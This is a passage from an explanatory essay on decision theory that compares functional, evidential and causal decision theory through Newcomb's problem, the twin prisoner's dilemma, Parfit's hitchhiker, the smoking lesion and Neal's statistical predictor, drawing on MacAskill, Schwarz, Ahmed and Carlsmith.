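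The account fits people with settled decision-making habits better than people who are still undecided. Soares grants that someone wavering over Newcomb's problem draws on much more of themselves, including their temperament and the arguments they have just heard. If the predictor modelled only a simple procedure, she may not have modelled what makes the choice. So someone still asking whether to follow FDT can't assume that the predictor has run their procedure.

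### When do two systems run the same procedure?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a fact about which systems share a procedure. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in showing a minus sign when the ordinary one wouldn't and omitting it when the ordinary one would. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreign convention is the opposite of ours, both calculators run the same algorithm and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, which can be interpreted either way. What you should do under functional decision theory would then depend on how somebody chose to interpret the symbols.

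One could reply that the calculators don't need to share an algorithm. On either reading, you can work out one display from the other by a fixed rule, so a single node for the sum can have arrows to both. This deals with the minus sign, but MacAskill's broader worry is that, with enough freedom in how to map physical states onto symbols, very many processes run very many algorithms. If some part of the American economy happened to mirror your procedure, then to suppose that your procedure gave a different output, you would have to suppose a different economy, which is plainly irrelevant to your choice of boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that rules out such mappings. The lack of one hardly matters for exact copies, because the same code on the same kind of machine gives the same result however you label the states, but it does matter when the other party is built differently, as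 every human predictor is.

MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run or represent your procedure. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where you come from. Or perhaps she painted the transparent box green because she knows you can't resist green things. FDT would presumably treat these links as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. A defender can reasonably reply that it should have depended on this. But then FDT doesn't support taking one box in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, which doesn't explain how the predictor works.

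A related objection is about where to draw the line. Suppose that some physical condition inclines you to take one box and also, by a blind mechanism, puts money in the box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If a person instead looks at the condition, infers what you will do, and puts the money in by hand, the FDT agent presumably takes one. MacAskill asks what happens in between, when the person only half understands what they are doing. At some point, a tiny change would have to reverse FDT's advice. Many sensible distinctions have blurred edges, so this isn't fatal, but it matters more when a million dollars depends on which side of the line a case falls.

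### Supposing that a computation came out differently

To compare outputs, an FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed computation came out differently, which is a contradiction, as we saw with the exact copy. A CDT agent only has to suppose that a small miracle happens just before it chooses, which is not contradictory.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison is fair while you don't know what your procedure will output. But they also describe an FDT agent who is almost certain that she takes one box and must still work out what would happen if she took both. She is more like a mathematician who has seen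 a theorem proved and still asks what would follow if it were false.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* adds two difficulties. First, while you suppose the false output, you presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which entail that the output is false. Your degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, but a standard theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares want to borrow for FDT assumes that they obey those laws. Second, it is unclear whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would also give different answers to other problems. If it would, FDT could recommend an act here because of what a different act would achieve somewhere else.

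Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the idea of avoiding these problems by supposing that you used a different procedure. The predictor forecast the output of your actual procedure, so imagining a different one only in your own head doesn't change the forecast. You would also have to imagine that everyone who models you has modelled the new procedure, which again raises the question of what else changes. Schwarz's alternative is to suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, but you then have to decide whether your copy is that kind of agent too.

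For now, Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. MacDermott and colleagues point out that you could in principle discover a causal graph by assigning acts at random to people like yourself and recording the results. For EDT, it would be enough to watch such people choose. But nobody can say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal how the world would look if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere. The description of the exact-copy case supplies the missing arrows, though real people facing real predictors have to guess them.

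### A policy worth having

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an example named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

Suppose she misjudges honest people and liars equally often. If you would pay, your expected loss is about $11,000, mostly from the 1% chance that she wrongly takes you for a liar, and if you wouldn't, it is $990,000. It is clearly better to be a payer. But once you are in the city, paying causes nothing good, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent refuses too, because they already know they are safe and losing $1,000 would be bad news. The driver therefore leaves both in the desert.

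Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker problem with Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she forecasts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full. According to CDT and EDT, you should take both boxes, since you can see the million, but according to FDT you should leave the $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because refusing to pay the driver means cheating someone who saved your life. If so, intuition about the hitchhiker may be a moral judgement and a poor guide to self-interest.

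FDT makes two separate changes to CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues pull them apart. One is to treat the procedure as shared. The other is to choose a whole policy without updating on what you have observed. Each of the three theories has a version that chooses an act in the light of the evidence and a version that chooses a policy in this way:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
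|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, choosing an act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT, choosing a policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT, choosing an act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT, choosing a policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT, choosing an act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT, choosing a policy (the usual version) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

So the policy, rather than the shared procedure, explains leaving $1,000 in plain sight. An evidentialist can adopt policies too. In the termite letter case, that would mean refusing to pay, since a policy of paying costs $990 more on average.

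MacAskill's main objection is to this part of the theory. He defends Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know for certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you most. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take Right, and she left a note to tell you so. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Nobody else is left in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect.

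FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Left saves $100 in every case but one in a trillion trillion, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill finds this absurd, because you can see the bomb. (She made her forecast by running a simulation of you, which raises the separate question of whether you are the simulation.)

Soares denies that such choices pass up a guaranteed payoff. When you stand in the city and imagine leaving without paying, you imagine something that can't happen if the driver judged you correctly, because she would have left you to die in the desert. If she misjudged you, everyone agrees that you should keep the money. Carlsmith suggested, however, that since you are already in the city, not paying would just show that she had misjudged you. Soares answered that this treats her accuracy as something you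 control, but he conceded that it is fair to object to imagining yourself in the desert when you remember arriving in the city. That concession matters more in MacAskill's example, where the FDT agent takes Left by reasoning about a world without a bomb and then dies in the world that has one.

Schwarz thinks that defenders of FDT confuse designing an agent with deciding what an agent should do. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over a lifetime should consider which dispositions attract blackmail and which deter it. An agent who already faces a blackmailer and can escape ruin by paying $1 should pay. Schwarz adds that the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and one with enough pride will defy a blackmailer. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes,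 but Schwarz says that such situations practically never arise.

He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make life worse. You know that having children would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. Father and son may never face exactly the same problem, but if they do, the son makes himself miserable to secure an existence he already has.

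### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent might get the benefits of a policy by ordinary causal means. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent who can make an unbreakable resolution. Before the predictor studies her, she will resolve to take one box, because the resolution causes the forecast that gets her the million. He argues that a CDT agent who could modify herself would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker in a large class of problems.

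The class has a limit, as the example of the copies shows. Suppose that the authorities copy a CDT program on Monday, let it rewrite itself on Tuesday, and copy it again on Wednesday. On Friday it will play one game against each copy. On Tuesday the program has good reason to write in "cooperate with Wednesday's copy", because the copying will carry over that instruction and so cause the copy to cooperate. But Monday's copy already exists, so nothing the program does on Tuesday can affect it. Cooperating with it would cost $1,000 and cause no benefit, so the program writes in an exception for Monday's copy. If Monday's copy has had the same inputs in an identical room, it makes the same exception, and each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 each would have got if both had cooperated.

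Yudkowsky and Soares say that, in general, CDT advises you to stop using it for future dilemmas but to keep using it for those already under way. They think that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Some causalists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time. They can compare the predictor to someone who pays a million dollars to anybody who believes that the sky is green. You would benefit from acquiring the belief, but it would still be false. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice, however you arrive at it, whereas the person who pays for the belief rewards a way of thinking. This weakens the comparison, but a causalist can still say that a disposition may be worth acquiring even if some of the acts it leads to are not worth doing.

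The date of the copying doesn't matter to an FDT agent. It cooperates with both Monday's copy and Wednesday's because they run the same procedure on the same problem.

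## Test whether the correlation survives your deliberation

Other people and most other programs are only roughly like you, so how closely their choices match yours is a matter of degree. Carlsmith starts with small departures from the perfect case. Perhaps the copying introduced a few errors, or you have a blue hat and your copy has a red one, or chance events differ slightly between the two rooms. You might no longer be able to make a particular sentence appear on the distant whiteboard. But a hat rarely affects a choice about $1,000,000, so the two of you would still very probably press the same button.

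Some small differences matter more. Suppose a light in your room comes on once the copy has chosen, but the copy saw no such light. Some people who would otherwise cooperate see the light, decide that they can no longer influence the copy's choice, and defect. If you are like them, your choice with the light on is weak evidence of what the copy chose without it.

### How little correlation EDT needs

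Write a for the probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, and b for the probability that they cooperate if you defect. With the same payoffs as before:

V(cooperate) = a × $1,000,000

V(defect) = b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

As in Newcomb's problem, EDT therefore recommends cooperating whenever a − b is greater than 0.001. If a match is equally likely whichever button you press, EDT recommends cooperating when the probability of a match exceeds 50.05%.

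Lewis gave a version of this threshold that also works when a match is more likely after one choice than after the other. The average of the two chances of a match must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is again 50.05%.

Suppose your partner is a generous person who you think is 90% likely to cooperate if you defect and 90.2% likely if you cooperate. Your choices then have a 10% chance of matching if you defect and a 90.2% chance if you cooperate. The average is 50.1%, which is above the threshold, and cooperating is worth $902,000 against $901,000 for defecting. The decision depends on how much your own choice changes your estimate of your partner's, and here a change of 0.2 percentage points is enough to favor cooperating.

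Lewis thought an ordinary fellow prisoner might well meet so low a standard. For an evidentialist, the hard part is working out a and b, which must be your probabilities when you choose. By then you know a good deal about yourself that no population survey covers.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT shows why this matters. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion both causes cancer and leads people to smoke. You would mildly enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke, because you already have the lesion or you don't. But smoking appears to be evidence that you have the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke.

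We can test this with an invented population of 1,000 people, half of whom have the lesion. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and 90% of those with it want to, compared with 10% of those without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people who want to smoke do so, as do 10% of people who don't want to.

| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
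| Everyone | 365 of 450 (81%) | 135 of 550 (25%) |
| People who want to smoke | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People who don't want to smoke | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

In the population as a whole, smokers are more than three times as likely as non-smokers to have the lesion. Among people who want to smoke, there is no difference at all. The desire screens off the act: once you know whether someone wants to smoke, learning whether they do smoke gives you no further evidence about the lesion. In symbols:

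P(lesion | smokes, wants to smoke) = P(lesion | wants to smoke)

Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that smoking is worth $1,000 to you. With the figures for everyone, EDT values smoking at about −$810,000 and abstaining at about −$245,000. But if you know that you want to smoke, the second row applies, and smoking is worth −$899,000 and abstaining −$900,000. EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does, because knowing about your desire has already raised the probability that you have the lesion, and abstaining doesn't lower it.

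This reply is called the tickle defence, after the felt urge, or "tickle", that reveals the lesion. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a tickle more generally as a reliable signal of the underlying state.

Ahmed's book-length defence of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), endorses the tickle defence and gives a more everyday example. You wake up to find all your clocks broken, so you may already be late for work. You could run, but people who run to work tend to be late already. Should you walk to avoid the bad news?

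Suppose that 100 commuters know the time. The 40 who are late all run, and the 60 who are on time all walk. Another 100 have no working clock. Fifty of them run and 50 walk, and 20 in each group are late. In total, 60 of the 90 runners are late (67%), but only 20 of the 110 walkers are (18%). The difference comes entirely from the people who know the time and run because they are late. If you have no clock either, you belong in the second group, where 40% are late whether they run or walk. You might as well run, since you will get there sooner. If the light through the curtains makes you suspect that you are late, that hunch is already evidence, and acting on it gives you no further evidence.

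### When you can't observe what moves you

The tickle defence assumes that whatever links your act to the bad outcome works through your beliefs and desires, and that you know them well enough, but either assumption can be false.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that also affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. You could observe all your desires and still learn something about the lesion from whether your hand reached the cigarette. Ahmed answers that your choice here is whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the lesion even if succeeding is, so EDT tells you to try.

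Unknown desires are a bigger problem. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz points out that decision theory requires you to choose what is best by your actual beliefs and desires, which you can do without knowing what they are. He describes a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Every carrier ends up smoking, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that you aren't one. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, which seems to be bad advice. Schwarz isn't certain the case is coherent, but he finds no obvious fault in it.

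A milder version needs no hidden desires. Suppose everybody wants to smoke and the lesion only makes the desire stronger. You know you want to smoke, but you may not know whether your desire is stronger than other people's. Smoking is then still some evidence that you have the lesion.

Ahmed suggests that you would discover your desire by deliberating. Schwarz replies that the discovery comes too late. If you are certain that you will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but you have already made up your mind. If you are only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Paul Christiano accepts EDT's advice in such cases, arguing that anyone who lacks a critical fact can make a choice that looks bad. Carlsmith is less sure, because abstaining looks like a mistake you should be able to avoid even if you don't fully understand your own psychology.

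### Can deliberation remove every correlation?

The tickle defence may have a consequence that evidentialists who welcome it don't want. Suppose your little finger tickles exactly when the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full. Once you have checked your finger, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something like this tickle. In his view, whatever the predictor relied on must influence a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. He called this knowledge a metatickle. If he is right, EDT agrees with CDT both in Newcomb's problem and against a twin.

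The philosopher Brian Skyrms tested the idea by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. The agent starts out unsure what she will do and becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Skyrms assumed that the difference her choice makes to the probability that the box is full shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. While she is undecided, the difference is large, so taking one box looks better and she leans that way. When she is nearly sure of taking one box, the difference is almost zero and the extra $1,000 makes taking two boxes look better, so she leans back. From many starting points, she gets stuck just short of certainty that she will take one box.

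Huttegger drops the assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as long as she deliberates, because she keeps learning about her inclinations even while undecided. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap is small enough, two boxes look better and continue to do so. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT agree more widely than people had thought, and conflict only when a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

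The result depends on the gap between a and b closing, which can't happen against an exact copy. As long as you give each act a nonzero probability, a is 1 and b is 0, and nothing you notice about yourself can screen off a guaranteed match.

If your partner is merely similar to you, whether the correlation survives your deliberation depends on what you share. If you are alike only in being greedy, your choice adds little evidence about theirs once you have noticed your own greed. But if you also tend to reach the same conclusion from the same considerations, reaching your conclusion gives you new evidence about theirs.

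Schwarz describes a realistic set-up of this second kind. You take a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box, and tells you any money you take will go to your favourite charity. She says you took the same pill yesterday and faced the same choice. If you took only the opaque box yesterday, it contains $1,000 today. Otherwise it is empty. You have watched her do this with other people, and she has correctly foreseen what they would do.

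Yesterday's choice stands in for the predictor. Since r is 0.01, Lewis's formula implies that EDT recommends taking one box if the average chance of a match is above 50.5%. The tickle defence is much weaker here than in the lesion case, because you probably had the same urge yesterday and thought the same things about it. If you resist the urge today, you probably resisted it yesterday too. Schwarz thinks many people in this position would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth.

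Carlsmith sees a tension here, because an evidentialist wants the tickle defence to work in the lesion case, but if it works everywhere, little separates EDT from CDT. He would lose most of his interest in a version of EDT that recommended neither taking one box nor cooperating with a twin. So an evidentialist can't decide in advance that deliberation removes every correlation or that it removes none.

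### Trial runs with play money

Carlsmith takes another test from Drescher. Before you face Newcomb's problem with real money, you practise with Monopoly money as often as you like. The opaque box is full whenever you take only that box and empty whenever you take both. The predictor is right even when you reach for one box and grab the second at the last moment, or choose by counting the letters in a sentence you have just made up. Before long you feel that you can decide what the box contains, and by the time you play for real money, you know what each choice leads to.

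The test is whether your copy's choice would still match yours whatever you chose and for whatever reason. An exact copy passes, but a rough copy probably fails because small differences in psychology would soon lead the two of you to experiment in different ways.

The smoking lesion case also fails. Imagine living 1,000 practice lives in the population from the table, where half of all people have the lesion, and abstaining in every one. If the population's correlation holds across your lives, you have the lesion in only about 245 of them. But if you get the lesion as often as other people do, you have it in about 500. The two figures would agree only if you smoked in 450 of your lives, which is the population's rate of smoking.

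Something has to give. Perhaps you can't play around freely after all, and somehow always end up smoking in about 450 lives. Perhaps the share of people with the lesion changes to suit your choices, but then you really do seem to control who has it, and Carlsmith begins to wonder whether abstaining is so foolish. Or the correlation disappears once you choose for reasons of your own, which is much the most natural answer. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the predictor can fill the box as often as your choices require. (The termite letter fails differently: by refusing to pay you could make the letters rarer, but you would have termites just as often.)

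The practice runs won't persuade a causalist, who can make her usual point about the extra $1,000 after every run. Carlsmith admits that he has no deep answer to it. But the runs do show that the correlation lacks the weakness of the smoking case, where it depends on one particular motive.

Carlsmith doesn't require every case to pass this test. A predictor might be accurate only when real money is at stake, because people choose playfully when nothing depends on the choice. You and a rough copy might make up different sentences in practice runs and still both choose the million. Carlsmith thinks you should take one box, or cooperate, in these cases too, because the correlation that matters is the one that holds under the incentives of the real choice. Failing the test weakens the feeling of control, but your choice may still be evidence of what the predictor or the copy did.

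### Voting on an island

Suppose you want more people to vote in an election. You live on an isolated island in a late time zone, and the polls everywhere else have closed. Could you have a reason to vote because your voting makes it more likely that other people voted?

Carlsmith distinguishes this from the schoolteacher's question, "What if everyone did that?" The teacher doesn't expect everyone to do it, whereas you would be voting because you expected turnout elsewhere to be higher if you voted. For an evidentialist, that makes sense only if you should expect higher turnout given that you vote *for this reason*. You should if the other voters were exact copies of you with the same inputs. With real voters, it depends on how much evidence your choice still gives you about them.

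You already know much of what you might learn from your own vote, such as whether you follow politics, whether you voted last time and whether this campaign has bored you. If it has bored you, it has probably bored others, and voting anyway doesn't make it less boring for them. But a very small correlation could matter in a large electorate. Suppose that 10 million people elsewhere can vote, and that your voting raises your estimate of each one's chance of having voted by one in 100,000. You should then expect 100 more votes elsewhere than if you had stayed at home. Nobody could measure a correlation that small, so you could easily be wrong about whether it exists.

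Abram Demski emphasises that the more your choice depends on unusual decision theory, the less evidence it provides about people who don't think that way. Most people vote out of habit or duty, or because a friend offers them a lift. If you vote because of an argument about acausal control, your vote is mainly evidence that the same argument persuades others who have considered it. Suppose there are 1,000 such people among the 10 million. Even if every one of them does exactly as you do, your choice is evidence about only those 1,000 votes, not about how the other 9,999,000 people will act.

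This doesn't eliminate the correlation. Carlsmith allows that many people may reason in roughly the same way without having a theory of it. Someone who thinks "if people like me don't bother, we'll lose" may be one of them. How many such people there are is an empirical question, and the answer may not support the common-sense view.

### The guards in the camps

Carlsmith finds another example even stranger. You are reading about prison camps in the First World War. They sound horrible, but the account leaves many details open, and you hope the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. You and the guards are human, with very similar genes and some shared influences, so perhaps you make decisions in vaguely similar ways. Does this give you a weak reason to be kinder to people now?

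Your general temperament may be slight evidence about human beings, and so about the guards. But you have known your temperament for years, and one more kind act adds very little evidence. If you are kind *in order to* get better news about the camps, it adds even less, since hardly any guard can have had that motive. Repeating the choice doesn't help either. You could be kind on Monday and cruel on Tuesday, but the guards behaved in only one way, which can't match both days. At most, your conduct as a whole could be evidence about theirs.

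Some people will say that the correlation is too weak. Others will think it is a mistake to try to improve the past at all, however strong the correlation. A causalist can consistently hold the second view, but someone who would cooperate with Monday's copy on Friday can't, and has to rely on the correlation being weak. A weak correlation is a good reason to ignore the guards in practice, but the claim that it is weak depends on facts about people and could in principle turn out to be wrong.

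### Two mistakes about the correlation

A correlation that holds across a population may not hold for you once you account for how you made your choice. If 60% of voters choose the winning candidate and you know only that someone voted, you should think it 60% likely that they backed the winner. But if you chose between the two candidates by tossing a coin, your own chance of having backed the winner is about 50%, even though you are one of those voters. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* claims more broadly that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem aren't examples once we allow for screening off. The smoker and the late commuter both fit that claim.

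The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correlation because it isn't causal. Psychologists call people's habit of treating their own preferences as typical the "false consensus effect". Ahmed argues that this habit need not be irrational, since your own choice can be reasonable evidence about people like you. A causalist can agree. If she has just defected against someone who thinks much as she does, and a bystander offers her an even bet on what her partner did, she should bet on defection. She still denies that this evidence gave her a reason to cooperate, but because the correlation was real, she needs the argument from causal dominance to show that it didn't.

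## Ask how the predictor predicts, and how well

The best decision can differ between two predictors even if both are right nine times in ten. One may have studied people like you, while the other somehow saw what you were going to do. You can't tell from the success rate alone what connects your choice to the money in the box.

### Traits, simulations and news from the future

The waiter who guesses your order predicts from your traits, in this case your habits. Against a predictor who works the same way, CDT recommends taking both boxes, because taking one box doesn't give you the traits of a one-boxer.

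A predictor who simulates you runs your decision process in advance and notes the result. Her forecast matches your choice for the same reason that two copies of you would make the same choice. Simulation also raises the question of whether you might be the simulated copy, which needs separate discussion.

An oracle's forecast is caused by the act it predicts. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow says you have foreknowledge when you know something about the future and the future events caused your belief. Most knowledge of the future isn't foreknowledge in this sense. For example, you know it will snow in Toronto next winter because of what happened in earlier winters. But an oracle perceives the future as other people perceive the present, perhaps because she is a time traveller or because her eyes detect particles that travel faster than light.

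Suppose an oracle fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Your taking one box causes her to foresee it, which causes her to put in the million. This is backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Your choice now causes the contents of the box, so the argument from causal dominance no longer applies. CDT values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, as EDT does, so both theories recommend taking one.

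A case meant to separate the theories must therefore exclude oracles, and the chooser has to believe that it does. Write c for your probability that the predictor really sees the future. Taking one box makes you $999,000 better off if she does and $1,000 worse off if she doesn't, so CDT recommends one box when

c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

and so when c is above 0.001. Someone who had watched a predictor succeed thousands of times without a mistake might reasonably put the chance of backward causation higher than one in a thousand. A causalist could then take one box without conceding anything to acausal control.

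Backward causation doesn't give you control over everything the oracle talks about. In one of Gallow's examples, you and your sister each have a present under the Christmas tree. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and an oracle tells you that you will put it on the one with the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present would be excellent news. But while your act helps to cause what the oracle foresaw, it doesn't affect what is in the presents, because Santa wrapped them without consulting her. Under CDT, you therefore have no reason to put the sticker on one present rather than the other. In Newcomb's problem with an oracle, your choice does affect the money, because the forecast determines whether it goes in the box.

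### What a genuine Newcomb problem requires

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted so long because people discuss the problem too abstractly. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions that a real version would have to meet. The choosers are humans who want to get as much money as they can from this one round. The predictor is physical and can't see the future. She examines each person, makes her forecast and fills the boxes. The person starts thinking about the choice only after that, with plenty of time and the freedom to reach a new conclusion. The choosers can't all be perfectly rational, because they would all choose alike and anybody could predict them.

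The predictor must also be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, because a good overall score isn't enough. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first met the problem, he thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could achieve about 90% accuracy by always predicting "both". She would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box would always be empty, so your choice would give you no evidence about its contents.

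Neal puts most weight on a condition about what the chooser knows. Write C for "the forecast is correct", R for the predictor's accuracy, and B for everything you know that might bear on it, including how your deliberation has gone so far. The condition is:

P(C | you take one box, B) = P(C | you take both boxes, B) = R

Under EDT, the predictor's record matters only if it still applies to you given B. Neal gives an example where it doesn't, a game show invented by the philosopher Christopher Viger and two colleagues. Its predictor, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque box empty. But she knew that philosophy students nearly always take both, so she could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. EDT therefore also tells her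 to take both.

Choosing at random can violate the condition too. Suppose half the participants use a randomising device that picks one box 80% of the time, and the other half use a device that picks one box 20% of the time. A predictor who can tell the two halves apart will be right 80% of the time. But if you set your device to 80%, you can infer that she predicted one box and that the million is there, whatever the device picks.

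### A predictor that someone could build

Several philosophers doubt that anyone could ever face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has every feature people naturally read into the description. Ahmed calls the problem science fiction, even when the predictor is only 90% accurate. José Luis Bermúdez examined the supposed real-life examples in 2018 and found that none qualified. He challenged his opponents to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to assign the required probabilities.

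Neal describes a predictor who needs only statistics. She sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall or have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. She doesn't have to know why the groups differ. Such groups differ in almost everything else they do, so it would be surprising if they all took one box equally often.

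In one of his examples, the larger of two groups contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The smaller group contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 850 |

If the predictor follows the majority in each group, she forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and both boxes for everyone in the larger. She is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two rates equal, she forecasts one box for each member of the larger group with a probability of 13.9%. On average, she is then right about five or six more of the 40 one-boxers in that group and wrong about roughly 106 more of the two-boxers. This makes her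 right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the best equal rate she can get from these groups. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000.

The percentages are invented, and a real predictor would have to measure them. Asking people what they would do isn't reliable, because they may act differently when the money is real. Neal's predictor instead lies to a first batch of people. She tells them that she is already accurate, perhaps bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants, and records what everyone does. If she can't reach the accuracy she claimed, she tries a lower claim on a new batch, and repeats this until the claim matches what she can achieve. After that, she can tell people the truth. Neal thinks she would probably find a match above 50.05%, the accuracy above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices, but he admits that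 she might not.

Her participants must also not know how her method applies to them. If you don't know which group you belong to, your choice is evidence about it, and the 77% applies to you. If you know your group and the predictor's rule, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, because everyone in the smaller group gets a full one and everyone in the larger group has a 13.9% chance of one, whatever they choose. EDT then recommends taking both boxes. The predictor therefore has to keep her groups secret, or define them by something people can't easily check, such as a gene variant.

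In an intermediate case, you know your group but have little idea how its members choose. Neal calculates how likely you should then think it is that a predictor who is 70% accurate overall is right about you. If there are two equally large groups and you know nothing that distinguishes them, the probability is still 70%. If one group has 80% of the population and the other 20%, it is about 72% for members of the larger group and 63% for members of the smaller. Strong prior opinions about the groups can change these figures much more. In his most extreme example, a member of the smaller group should think the prediction 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box, but only 28.7% likely if she takes both.

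Neal's condition clearly fails for her. But the two figures average 52.8%, above the threshold of 50.05%, so under EDT she should take one box (an expected $769,000, against $714,000 for both). The two theories can therefore conflict in cases that don't meet Neal's definition, which makes Bermúdez easier to answer than Neal's condition suggests.

Private knowledge is harder to deal with. You might think of an argument so unusual that you doubt any predictor working from a list of traits could have allowed for it. Neal accepts that whether real participants would trust the accuracy figure is an empirical question that probably nobody will settle, but he says his argument needs only a case we can easily imagine without magic or future technology.

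### Is two boxes right against this predictor?

Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. At 60% accuracy, he presumed, everyone would take both boxes. But EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000

V(both boxes) = 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000

Neal suspects that many people would still take one box if the predictor were 60% accurate. Anyone who takes one box against a 99% accurate predictor because the expected payoff is higher has no obvious reason to switch at 60%, since the expected payoff is still $199,000 higher.

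Neal concludes that you should take both boxes against any predictor who relies on group statistics. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their food, churches and reading. Some of these differences affect how people think about the boxes. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and you don't know which, or how they are connected to your choice. Neal argues that if you knew the whole story, whatever it was, it would be clear that you should take both boxes, so you should also take both when you don't know it.

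To persuade people who don't share this intuition, Neal builds up to Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Suppose everybody wants to smoke equally, and the lesion instead affects which rule people use to make decisions. The urge to smoke then no longer reveals who has the lesion, so the tickle defence doesn't apply, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks you should still smoke, for the same reason as in the original case. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, since a realistic one would also cause smoking in people who had never heard that smoking was a bad sign. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard this.

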